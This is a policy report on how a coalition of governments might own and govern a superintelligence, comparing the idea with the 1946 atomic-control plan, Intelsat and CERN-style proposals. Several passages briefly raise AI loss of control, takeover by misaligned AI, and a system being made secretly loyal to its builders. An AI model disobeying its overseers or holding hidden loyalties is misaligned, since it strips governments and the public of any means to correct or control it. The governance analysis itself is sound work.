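# Placing a superintelligence under an international coalition

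## What it would mean to put a superintelligence under a coalition

A superintelligence is an AI system, or a set of them, far more capable than the best people at nearly every intellectual task. Nobody has built one yet, though several companies are trying. A system that could outmatch every state in science, industry and war raises the question of who should be able to command it. One possible answer is a coalition of governments that jointly owns the system and decides what it may do. The coalition would exercise that control through its own organisation, called "the body" in this report.

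Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the UN Security Council on September 23, 2026, that if AI is to be democratic, laboratories in San Francisco cannot make the important decisions, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *KI-topper til FN*. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, named three threats that no country can contain alone: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). Joint ownership could make misuse rarer, since fewer people would have access to the system. It would spread power among the members but concentrate it against everyone else. It would do nothing by itself to prevent loss of control, because a system that disobeys a company will also disobey nine governments.

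### The basic terms

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks. In a training run, computers process enormous amounts of data and gradually adjust the network's internal numbers, called model weights, until it performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model, even without the maker's consent. Control over a model therefore depends largely on who has the weights and the computers to run them.

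Compute means both the chips and data centres that train and run AI and the amount of calculation they do. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it uses. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research group Forethought, includes a draft treaty that sets its threshold for oversight at 10^27 FLOP. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take about 32,000 years to perform that many operations. A set of 100,000 such chips would take about four months, but few actors have that many. Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts the US share of the world's AI compute at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%.

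Alignment is the task of making an AI system's goals and behavior match its developers' intentions. Developers write those intentions down in a model specification, also called a constitution, which sets out how the system should behave and whom it should obey. The system follows this document only to the extent that alignment succeeds.

Several proposals treat artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the stage before superintelligence. Under Forethought's demanding definition, AGI can do essentially every economically useful task that people can, and more cheaply than the relevant humans at any level of expertise.

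The word "superintelligence" has more than one meaning in late 2026. The White House announced in September that President Trump and President Xi had agreed to call the whole technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), so an American official who speaks of "SI" may mean an ordinary chatbot. Campaigners for a ban use the word more narrowly. Andrea Miotti, who runs the non-profit ControlAI, defines superintelligence as swarms of autonomous systems able to outcompete humanity "and which no human can control" (Miotti, *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*). By that definition, no coalition could control a superintelligence. The definition at the head of this section concerns only capability, so it leaves open whether a coalition could control one.

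### Inspecting, owning, forbidding

An international body could do three different jobs. The first is to inspect AI that others build. This is the model behind the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway launched in September 2026. They want UN members to explore an institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds (Asianet Newsable, *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*, 2026). Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which oversees nuclear safety and non-proliferation (Anews, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026). Such an inspectorate would own no models, and companies would continue to build them and decide what they do.

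An international body could instead own and run one system. Forethought defines an international AGI project as one that several governments sponsor and meaningfully oversee, and that develops AGI and then superintelligence. Such a body hires the developers, holds the weights and decides what the system is for.

A coalition could instead forbid superintelligence for now. Miotti argues that only a worldwide ban would address the risk of extinction, and that merely slowing down would not. On September 8, 2026, the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence in Britain and require the government to push for an international ban. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have announced legislation with a similar aim. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to an earlier article by Miotti, objects that restrictions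 could block tools people need against other dangers, such as a universal vaccine against new viruses.

This section is mainly about a coalition that owns a superintelligence, but such a coalition would also have to restrict what others build and inspect them to know whether they comply. It has gained little if a rival builds a second superintelligence. Forethought's plan therefore has members promise not to train models above the threshold without the body's permission, and to accept oversight when they do. Non-members get economic benefits for similar restraint. The monopoly is also meant to improve safety, because a developer without close rivals can slow down without being overtaken, and even a pause of a few months at a critical point might help a great deal. A ban on building superintelligence only postpones the question of who should own it, unless the ban is permanent.

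### How the first AGI project could become a world government

The case for taking ownership so seriously rests on an argument by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (January 2026). They argue that whoever first builds AGI may end up governing the world without anyone having planned it. They present the note as work in progress and hold its policy lessons weakly. Because the argument is a chain of conditional steps, it helps to ask what each step requires and what happens if that condition isn't met.

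Putting a superintelligence under a coalition begins with the model specification, which sets out what the AGI is aligned to. Even a project that has built AGI and knows how to align it has to decide who chooses that specification. The most obvious arrangement gives the project's governing board the final say on what unclear parts of the specification mean and on any changes to it. The board then controls how its AGI behaves, and how the later systems that the AGI builds behave. This assumes that alignment succeeds. If it fails, the board has no real control, and the likely outcome is a takeover by misaligned AI, which the note lists separately and in which no government of any kind is in command. Some people in the industry, including Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, doubt that the assumption can hold for long.

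The next step is an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in capability that occurs when AI does the work of improving AI. AGI would then lead quickly to superintelligence. This step depends on how fast progress is and how long it lasts. If AI systems become ten times as efficient each year, a leader six months ahead of its rival has systems about three times as efficient. Forethought treats a gain of five orders of magnitude within one year as a possibility that political leaders might come to take seriously, and at that rate the same six months would make the leader's systems about 300 times as efficient. But if progress then reaches a limit, the rival reaches the same limit six months later and the gap closes. So a slow or short explosion leads to a more familiar world, in which competitors catch up and existing governments cope. A jointly owned project might still be useful there, but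 it would resemble Intelsat, the intergovernmental satellite organisation founded in 1964, more than a government.

Persuasion's reply to Miotti rejects the idea that a sharp transition to runaway superintelligence is near, but MacAskill and Hadshar's argument doesn't depend on a confident forecast. They call an intelligence explosion fairly likely, and claim only that present evidence cannot rule out the extreme version, which would be very fast, very sustained and very concentrated. That is enough to justify planning for the extreme version, but not to treat world government as the default result of building AGI.

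The last step turns superior technology into a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate every other actor. The note's examples are speculative: the project might automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army very rapidly, disarm other military powers without bloodshed, or stop rival projects by sabotage, persuasion or force. This step assumes that the explosion takes place largely inside the project, without much outside help, and that other states fail to check it in time. If the project still needs chips or manufacturing equipment from abroad, its suppliers can withhold them. Other governments could also threaten war and demand a copy of the weights. The project would then be a very strong power among several, and would have to bargain.

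If every premise holds, the project will at some point determine what happens next for everyone. It could give power back, for instance by publishing the weights or handing them to political leaders, but that would be its own choice. In that sense, it would be a de facto world government.

The type of owner matters too. A private company is the least likely to reach this position, because its home government starts with far more hard power, can watch what the company does and can take it over. A government's own project has no such authority above it, though other countries can still threaten it. A consortium of governments is even harder to stop, because it has more hard power than any one member, may include the whole semiconductor supply chain, and leaves fewer potential adversaries outside. This is awkward for supporters of a coalition, because the arrangement they favour makes a world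 government somewhat more likely to emerge.

In exchange, they get a lower risk of autocracy. MacAskill and Hadshar illustrate this with a deliberately simple model. Suppose the leader of a democratic country has a 20% chance of harbouring authoritarian aims. If *n* leaders would have to act together to make the project autocratic, the chance that all of them want to is 0.2^*n*: 20% for one leader, 4% for two and 0.16% for four. The model treats the leaders as independent, so it overstates how much a coalition lowers the risk. Allied governments go through the same crises and political fashions, and a strong member can put pressure on a weak one. *n* is also the number of members whose agreement the rules require, not the total number of members, so in this model a coalition of nine in which one government can decide alone still carries a 20% risk.

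### Who controls frontier AI in December 2026

Private companies own most of the leading American models, and the companies' home governments have power over them. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. It wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, which Anthropic understood to be a way around Fable's safeguards. The company said it disagreed with the decision but would comply. The order was the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends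 Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

The government relaxed the controls after about two weeks, and Anthropic committed to giving federal authorities its frontier models for testing before release. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the time ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Alignment with US interests differs from alignment with what the makers intend, and a coalition would have to decide whose interests the word refers to. French President Macron welcomed Washington's recognition that such models are dangerous but called its reaction "strictly nationalist" (Capacity, *AI bosses caution G7 frontier models are too dangerous to ignore*).

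The episode supports the claim that a government can overrule a company on its territory, at least while the company's models are less powerful than the state. But the order covered access and did not transfer the weights to the government. Being able to shut a model down does not give a state control over what the model does while it is running.

Washington's routine powers are weaker on paper. President Trump's executive order of June 2 allows developers to give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before sharing them more widely, but it does not authorise mandatory licensing. A bill from November would make reviews compulsory, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) nevertheless describes the resulting system as de facto licensing. OpenAI has also reportedly discussed giving the US government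 a 5% stake (Kalash, 2026, *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*), though a small stake held by one government would fall far short of joint control.

The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. According to the US Treasury secretary, their presidents also agreed in November to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, though VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Neither agreement gives either country any say over the other's models, and no international body owns a frontier system.

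### The parts of a controlling body

A coalition that wanted to own a superintelligence would first have to decide whether a new public laboratory or existing companies under contract should build it. It would need a voting rule, because members will disagree about what the system should do. The country that hosts the data centres could ignore a vote, keep the machines and carry on alone, so the members would also need joint custody of the weights and the compute, and some means of stopping the system.

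The model specification must state whose instructions the system follows when the board, a member government and an ordinary user want different things. The coalition must also be able to find rival projects and stop them. Countries outside it would live with its decisions without having voted on them, and if they expect to lose everything, they have reason to steal the weights or attack the data centres. What the coalition offers them therefore matters for security as well as fairness. Finally, governments need a reason to join, above all the United States, which might prefer to build alone. American officials worked through many of these problems in 1946, when they drew up a plan for international ownership of atomic energy.

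## The 1946 plan for an international atomic authority

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to place its atomic plants under an international authority and eventually to give up the bombs themselves. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes this as a rare moment when influential people in a state with a technological monopoly seriously considered giving it up. American officials had concluded that no country could keep the monopoly for long and that no military defence against the bomb was in sight.

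In January 1946 the UN General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission, with Soviet support, to work out a system of control. To prepare the American position, Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official. Acheson recruited a board of technical consultants under David Lilienthal, who chaired the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power agency. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, wartime director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, taught the others how atomic energy worked and drafted most of the plan. The Acheson-Lilienthal report came out in March.

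### Why the consultants preferred ownership to inspection

*The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a history written for Congress, explains why the consultants thought inspections would fail to enforce a ban on atomic weapons if nations kept control of atomic energy. Making fuel for a power station and making material for a bomb involve largely the same steps, so an inspector who found a working plant would still have to guess what its owner intended. To catch a diversion of material to weapons, inspectors would have to watch every stage from the mine onwards. That would take a great many inspectors, and the consultants expected Americans to resent the intrusion as much as anyone else.

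Inspectors would also need to know the newest methods at least as well as the people trying to evade them, but good physicists would not want to spend their careers as police. National programmes would make governments suspicious of one another. A government that distrusted its neighbour's reactors would have a reason to start a secret programme, so the arrangement would encourage violations that inspectors would then have to deal with.

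The consultants therefore wanted to take the dangerous work away from governments. An Atomic Development Authority would own the world's uranium and thorium mines, refine the ore, and run the plants that separate uranium or produce plutonium. It would also do research, including on weapons, so that it would recognise a new route to a bomb. Countries could still run small research reactors and power stations under licence, with fuel that the Authority had "denatured" by mixing in another isotope, which would spoil it as an explosive but leave it usable for power.

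This arrangement would make a breach easy to recognise. Only the Authority could mine uranium, so a government that mined it would break the treaty whatever its purpose, years before it could have a bomb. A government might instead seize an Authority plant on its own soil. The consultants estimated that it would then need about a year to make enough bombs to pose a serious threat, and in that time the other members could go to war with conventional weapons and bomb the plant. The Authority would spread its plants among many countries so that no single seizure would bring a large advantage. Lilienthal conceded that this amounted to a warning device, but he and Acheson thought absolute security unattainable.

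The plan's weak point was denaturing. Other scientists and General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, criticised the idea soon after publication, and it never worked in practice. Without denaturing, the Authority would have no safe fuel to distribute, so either it would have to run every power station or inspections would again be needed. The UN commission later allowed for national use of denatured fuel only if the technique proved feasible, and it also asked for broad powers of inspection.

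### What Baruch changed

On March 18 President Truman named Bernard Baruch, an elderly financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American position at the UN. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report. Mining executives lobbied him against international ownership of mines, and the plan he presented on June 14 left them in national or private hands, under the Authority's "dominion".

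Baruch's main addition was punishment for violations. A country that possessed a bomb, seized a plant or obstructed the Authority would face sanctions, possibly including war, and no permanent member of the UN Security Council could veto them. Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups unanimously opposed the idea as unworkable. Baruch replied that a warning of three months to a year left no time for debate. His position reversed American policy. A year earlier, during negotiations over the UN Charter, the United States had insisted on the veto because it would not let other governments send American forces to war without its consent.

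Under the Baruch Plan the United States would give up its bombs last, and only once the safeguards worked. The Authority would first survey the world's raw materials, and the United States would then hand over its information and plants in stages. The plan set no date for ending bomb production. Acheson's committee had insisted on stages before Baruch did. One of its members, the science administrator Vannevar Bush, argued that surrendering the bomb in one step would leave the Soviet Union militarily stronger, because it had kept a large army while the United States had sent most of its soldiers home.

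Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, understood the Soviet position. The Soviet Union's two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its research and of its uranium. Under the plan, it would have to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, since Washington could have walked out after the survey having given up very little. The disputed American stockpile held only about seven bombs at the end of 1946, a figure so secret that Truman was visibly shocked when he learned in 1947 how few there were.

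### The Soviet answer and the end of the talks

On June 19 the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out a control system. Each government would punish violators under its own law, and the Security Council veto would stay. The Americans objected that once the bombs were gone, nothing would guarantee that a treaty on control would follow. Wu notes that the Soviet side admitted this.

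Soviet objections to the American plan went well beyond the veto. Gromyko called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" because foreign managers would interfere in matters that belonged to each state. The United States and its allies had a majority at the UN, and a physicist advising the Soviet delegation expected that the Americans would in practice run any controlling body. Inspectors could locate targets for an attack in the Soviet Union. They would also see how severe the war damage was, which Stalin's government was trying hard to conceal.

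On December 31, 1946, the commission adopted a report based largely on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without the Soviet Union, but the commission still spent much of 1947 on its details, some of which bear directly on joint ownership. The Authority would hold its property in trust for all the members. The treaty would specify how plants and stockpiles were distributed among countries, because the commission thought this too important for world security to leave to the Authority's staff. Some searches for secret facilities would need a warrant.

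The Soviet Union made small concessions. It accepted periodic inspections of declared sites and suggested that the control body could decide by majority vote "in appropriate cases". Wu thinks Baruch may have missed a chance to bargain here, although Baruch had already resigned and it was his successors who could have bargained. In 1948 the commission reported an impasse. The Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution approving the commission's reports, and the General Assembly endorsed the majority plan in a non-binding vote of 40 to 6.

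While the United States had a monopoly on atomic bombs, some people there and in Britain wanted to use it. In a 1949 book, the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum that Moscow accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic facilities bombed by the United States. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb that August, and in November the General Assembly suspended the commission's work. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects and advises but does not own the nuclear industry. By then, prospectors had found so much uranium that controlling the mines was no longer workable, according to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), an account published by Los Alamos.

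### Why the plan failed

The dispute over the veto explains rather little of the plan's failure, although it got most of the attention at the time. If the Soviet Union had seized an Authority plant and vetoed its own punishment, the other members could still have gone to war, as Wallace pointed out. If they were unwilling to fight, no voting rule would have stopped a great power. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann made much the same objection to Baruch's clause barring such vetoes. Baruch had told Americans so firmly that the clause was essential that he could hardly drop it, and it gave Moscow a respectable reason to refuse. The clause did harm, but without it the Soviet government would still have faced foreign ownership and a survey of its uranium.

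The order of the steps was a more serious obstacle, because the order each side preferred left the other exposed. Inspections thorough enough to convince the United States that there was no secret Soviet programme would also have shown it which sites to bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any monitoring scheme could have satisfied the Americans without appearing to threaten the survival of the Soviet state.

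Distrust made every step look riskier. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke in February 1946, a month before the Acheson-Lilienthal report came out, and the American and Soviet governments were already quarrelling over Eastern Europe and Iran. According to Summerscales, Oppenheimer accepted that Soviet non-cooperation was a large part of why the plan failed, but he also blamed Washington for working through UN committees instead of approaching Soviet leaders directly. Some historians have suggested that American acceptance of a Soviet sphere in Eastern Europe might have won a concession on inspectors, which is possible but assumes that Stalin wanted an agreement.

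Stalin probably would not have accepted the plan. He was fully committed to building a bomb after August 1945, and forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given it up. Truman had lost interest by the middle of 1946, and his government then kept the talks going mainly for propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that any one of several causes would have been enough to make the plan fail. They think it might have succeeded only if history had been very different, for instance if Stalin had died in 1945 or the two countries had been equally strong.

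That judgement seems right about the plans actually proposed. It is less certain as a general judgement about international ownership, because this is a single case and historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones. A government's unwillingness also depends partly on the terms. Neither government made an offer that exposed both sides equally, so nobody knows how Stalin would have responded to one.

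### Secrecy and half-hearted support

The plan still got surprisingly far. It would have put an international body in charge of industrial plants inside sovereign states, and governments considered nothing similar for any other weapon in the 1940s. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that proposals which normally look naive can become official policy when a technology is shocking enough and ordinary politics seems to have failed.

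Official support for the plan was not always sincere. Byrnes set up Acheson's committee partly to stop Congress from taking over atomic diplomacy. Others expected the talks to fail and wanted the Soviet Union to take the blame. Baruch's team thought its first offer was the most the United States could safely give, and was content with no agreement because it expected the American lead to last for decades. Even Oppenheimer, a sincere supporter, had changed his mind by 1947 and was urging the American delegation to withdraw. Zaidi and Dafoe nevertheless think such a plan may need the support of hard-headed sceptics, because sceptics hold much of the power. For a coalition that wants to own a superintelligence, a government's speeches in favour are weak evidence of its commitment, and its willingness to hand over something it values is stronger evidence.

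In polls from September 1945, about 70% of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, but 90% thought the country could not keep that secret for long. A month later, 67% wanted the major countries to agree never to use the bomb, but only 17% supported control through the Security Council. The public supported the goal much more than the institution that might achieve it, and the spy scandal reduced support further.

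Secrecy distorted the government's own judgement as well. Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need about twenty years to build a bomb. Bush and the chemist James Conant had estimated three or four, and the Soviet test came four years after Hiroshima. Groves based his estimate on a secret American effort to buy up the world's uranium, and few people had the clearance to challenge him. Officials who believed him saw little urgency in reaching an agreement. The body that controls a superintelligence will also have secrets, so its members need independent access to the estimates of how close their rivals are to building one.

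### How far the comparison with AI holds

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI, and argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. People can use it to argue against a design that failed, or to make an ambitious one respectable enough to discuss. Emery-Xu and colleagues, for example, have explicitly revived the Acheson-Lilienthal idea of international control. But the differences between the technologies do matter when people want to copy an institution.

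The Authority's power rested on the scarcity of uranium, without which knowing how to build a bomb was useless. The nearest equivalent in AI is the advanced chip, a physical object from a concentrated supply chain. The consultants' best idea, that nobody should have to prove intent, carries over quite well to chips. Forethought's draft treaty would make any unauthorised training run above its threshold a breach. But uranium turned out to be more common than the planners believed, and a compute threshold can similarly become outdated if better methods let developers reach the same capability with less computation. Sastry and colleagues, in one of the studies Hatz covers, point out that chips are also harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive.

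Model weights have no nuclear counterpart. A thief can copy them without depriving the owner and immediately has a finished product, whereas stolen uranium still had to be made into a bomb. The 1946 plan counted on about a year between the seizure of a plant and a serious threat. A government that seized a data centre with usable weights inside might pose a serious threat immediately, leaving the other members no time to organise a response. Joint ownership of AI therefore needs stronger protection against seizure than the Authority did, because members could rely much less on early warning.

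The 1946 plan also took for granted that whoever owned a reactor controlled it, which nobody can assume of a superintelligence.

Everyone in 1946 had seen what the bomb could do. The danger from superintelligence is still a prediction, and Hatz finds that researchers often name the lack of agreement about AI's risks as an obstacle to copying nuclear institutions. This difference matters less than it seems, because shared fear was not enough in 1946. The destruction of two cities put the plan on the agenda but did not get it adopted. With superintelligence, shared fear may also come too late. The American monopoly on the bomb lasted four years after Hiroshima, but it gave the United States far from total power over other countries. If the first superintelligence gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage, other countries would already have lost their bargaining position by the time they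 saw its power demonstrated.

Nuclear weapons also reach a point where more of them add little. A country that can strike back after any attack is fairly safe, even if its enemy has a larger arsenal. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other's retaliation. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious plateau like this for AI. If there is none, governments that fail to agree at first cannot count on an easier second chance. The order of steps also matters even more than it did in 1946. A member that keeps its own superintelligence until the last stage could dominate the others throughout the transition, which gives them good reason to refuse such terms.

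The last large difference is who owns the technology. The American government had paid for the bomb and owned the plants that made it, so Truman could offer them to an international body without buying anything first. The main private obstacle was the mining industry, and even that changed the plan. AI already earns a great deal of money, and most of the leading American models belong to companies. A president who wanted to repeat the 1946 offer would first have to obtain a system from a company or pay for a new one.

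## Who would own and build the system

A coalition that starts without a system of its own could hire researchers to build one, pay a company to build one, or buy shares in a company and leave its managers in charge. These choices lead to very different kinds of control. Holding shares gives a government part of the profits and some votes at shareholders' meetings, while running the data centre lets it switch the machines off.

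The main proposals differ in who owns the system, who builds it, whether everyone else has to stop, and who gets the results.

### One laboratory and a ban everywhere else

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed the most centralised arrangement. A treaty would create a single laboratory to develop advanced AI and ban its development everywhere else. Miotti now campaigns for a worldwide ban on superintelligence.

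The member states would jointly support MAGIC, and its own scientists would do the research. Each member would order its cloud-computing companies to refuse training runs above a set size, with 10^24 FLOP as the suggested limit. Later the members would also track advanced chips and stop exporting them to countries that stayed out. MAGIC's scientists would start with systems about as capable as GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, and redesign them until they could prove them safe. They would move on to more capable systems only after that, and would stop if the proof failed. The first products would be scientific results, such as new medical treatments, which every member could have because sharing a discovery costs almost nothing.

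Security would be as tight as in a nuclear weapons programme. The machines would have no connection to the internet, and staff would accept monitoring of their private lives, prison for leaks and a ban on similar work after they left. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral site such as Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China.

Hausenloy and colleagues leave aside whether governments would agree to this, and they admit that wide membership conflicts with security. They propose that many countries join the ban but few take part in the most advanced research, so most members would give up their own projects without gaining access to the laboratory. Even safety research might be too dangerous to share. For example, a method for getting the same ability out of a smaller network could make the largest networks much more powerful if it leaked. The laboratory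 would therefore vet its findings before passing them even to researchers from member countries, so a government could jointly own MAGIC without knowing what it had discovered.

### What people mean by a "CERN for AI"

CERN is the European laboratory for particle physics, where governments share the cost of machines that none of them could easily afford alone. Many people have called for a "CERN for AI", but they have different institutions in mind. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) distinguishes five concepts and finds no consistent opinion about the form, function or purpose of such a body. To find out which would be most valuable, RAND proposes using Porter's five forces, a business strategy tool that examines existing rivals, possible new ones, substitutes for the product, and the bargaining power of suppliers and customers.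 These questions are useful because a public laboratory would buy its chips from the same few suppliers as private companies, and its member governments could buy those companies' models instead.

The most modest version would do only safety research. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a project that would give leading researchers computing power and access to advanced models so they could work on reducing the risks. The project could help with alignment, but companies would still own the systems it studied.

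Another version is meant to make Europe competitive. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen promised a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN does. *CERN for AI*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, argues that competing in large general-purpose models costs more than any single European government or company can invest. In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, the think tank estimated that catching up with the leading companies by 2026 would probably take about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips". The Paris Peace Forum cites CERN and Airbus, the European aircraft maker, as precedents for a partnership of "bridge powers", which it thinks could sell reliable AI to industries unwilling to depend on tools they cannot control.

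The American order of June 2026 that cut foreigners off from Fable 5 strengthened this argument. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, still thinks deals for access to American AI are the best course, but concludes that a country that wants real independence has to build a frontier system itself. Governments have funded much smaller projects. In September, Canada promised 150 million Canadian dollars and Germany 100 million euros for a model that LawZero, a Montreal organisation founded by Bengio, is developing, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*. Together, the two contributions would provide about 1,550 Canadian dollars per chip for 200,000 superchips, a small fraction of the price. LawZero's model is meant to speed up science and help people supervise AI agents, which may not require competing with the largest companies.

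Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, goes furthest and would merge the frontier efforts into one highly secure and transparent project. Only this version might give a coalition control of superintelligence, and it differs greatly from CERN. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, points out that fundamental physics never had to protect its results from theft. A laboratory with staff from all over the world, some perhaps with diplomatic protection, would find it very hard to keep model weights secret.

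A joint project could also be slow to set up. Seifert, in *All sounds good except when you look*, recounts that CERN's twelve founding states needed almost four and a half years to get from the first proposal, in December 1949, to a ratified convention. Frazier, in *Prioritizing International AI Research*, concludes from CERN's history that an AI version is unlikely to work, and prefers a body that assesses research, like the UN's climate panel. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues for an inspectorate instead, but would support a joint project if the leading companies joined it and development paused at the same time. That exception seems right, because without those conditions a public laboratory would be one more competitor in the race.

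### A project run by the United Nations

A UN project would have the strongest claim to speak for everyone, and Forethought thinks it would be more likely to include China than a project of democracies. But it would require more concessions to authoritarian governments and could deadlock in the Security Council. Bostrom adds that no international organisation runs a frontier AI project today, and that one with staff from nearly 200 countries would be hard to keep secure.

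A more basic problem is that the United States and China have about 90% of the world's AI compute between them, so a UN project without them would have a tenth of it at most. The United States, China and India did not sign the September call to explore an international institution for AI, according to The Indian Express' *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI*. That call concerned only standards and oversight, so governments that would not sign it are unlikely to hand the UN their best models.

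### States as owners and companies as builders

William MacAskill's plan for an "Intelsat for AGI", which Forethought published in January 2026, would have the existing companies work for a project founded by nine governments. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence with one another, while the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany supply essential parts of the chip industry. Taiwan, the most important chip manufacturer, would not be a founder, because its absence might make China more willing to join later.

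The project would own the models and hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop them. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would together hold 15%. Other countries and companies could buy 23%. The last 10% would go to countries in good standing, meaning non-members that refrain from training frontier models and from aggression. These countries would also get cheap but restricted access to the models. Countries that refused these terms would lose all trade related to AI.

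*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) likewise combines a public-private partnership among America's allies with separate institutions for inspection and non-proliferation.

MacAskill wants the project to pay for training runs three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, so that it gets far enough ahead to slow down later. On current trends, he expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If investors paid for such a run in proportion to their holdings, and also covered the 10% given away, the United States would owe about $580 billion and the other eight founders about $170 billion. MacAskill accepts that larger runs would also bring AGI sooner, in exchange for more control over when to stop and start. This makes sense only if the project does slow down, and governments that have spent hundreds of billions of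 dollars may be impatient for results.

If the coalition hired companies to build the system, it wouldn't need to assemble a new laboratory, but the companies' employees would understand the system better than the coalition would. They might even be able to make it secretly loyal to themselves. The coalition would need enough engineers of its own to check the work, and it would have to compete with the companies for a small pool of experts.

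### How Intelsat began and ended

In the early 1960s the United States was behind the Soviet Union in the space race but ahead in communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States used this lead. The telephone company AT&T, which carried almost all international calls from the United States, announced plans for its own satellite system in 1960. Most of its traffic went to Europe, so it had little commercial reason to serve poor countries. President Kennedy's government wanted to reach those countries before Soviet influence did. In April 1961, two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, Kennedy asked his aides how to win the space race, and they proposed a moon landing and a global satellite system.

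The Defense Department preferred that a private company own the satellite system because it expected that to be faster, while the State Department wanted public ownership so that it could negotiate with other governments. Congress compromised in 1962 by creating COMSAT, a private company. Telecommunications companies and the public each held half of its shares, and the president appointed three of its fifteen directors.

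The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in August 1964. The US government had kept the negotiations out of the UN because it feared Soviet delays and expected developing countries to demand equal votes. The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system, but they lacked the technology, so they bargained as a bloc for the best terms they could get. The United States began with about 60% of the votes, though it needed some allied support for important decisions.

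Intelsat's members contributed capital and paid fees to use the system. In exchange they got satellite service, a return on their investment and free access to the technical information. A country's companies could win contracts in proportion to its investment, but only if their price and quality were competitive. COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to build the satellites. The first was launched in April 1965, and by 1969 Intelsat reached every continent, in time to broadcast the moon landing. A Soviet rival, Intersputnik, followed in 1971 but stayed small, and Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communication for more than a decade.

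The founders had agreed quickly partly because they postponed the hardest questions. The 1964 terms were temporary, and everyone expected the next ones to be less favourable to the United States. New terms took effect in 1973 after four years of work. They capped the American share of votes at 40%, took management away from COMSAT by 1979 and made it easier for countries to set up regional systems.

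Competition then eroded Intelsat's position, first from domestic and regional satellites and in the 1990s from fibre-optic cables. It had to cut prices in rich countries, and its rules against price discrimination forced it to make the same cuts in poor ones, where it could otherwise have charged much more. After the Cold War, the United States also had less interest in using satellites to win friends. Rich countries withdrew their support, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

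### Where the comparison with AI fails

Intelsat shows that a country with a large technological lead may choose joint ownership without much foreign pressure, and may later give up its majority as promised. The United States gave up little by keeping that promise, because its armed forces had their own satellites and so nobody's security depended on who ran Intelsat. If the American military kept a separate superintelligence, the coalition would have no monopoly. Otherwise, Washington would have to share its most important weapon. Forethought recognises that military uses make the plan harder, but hopes that a small founding group could manage it.

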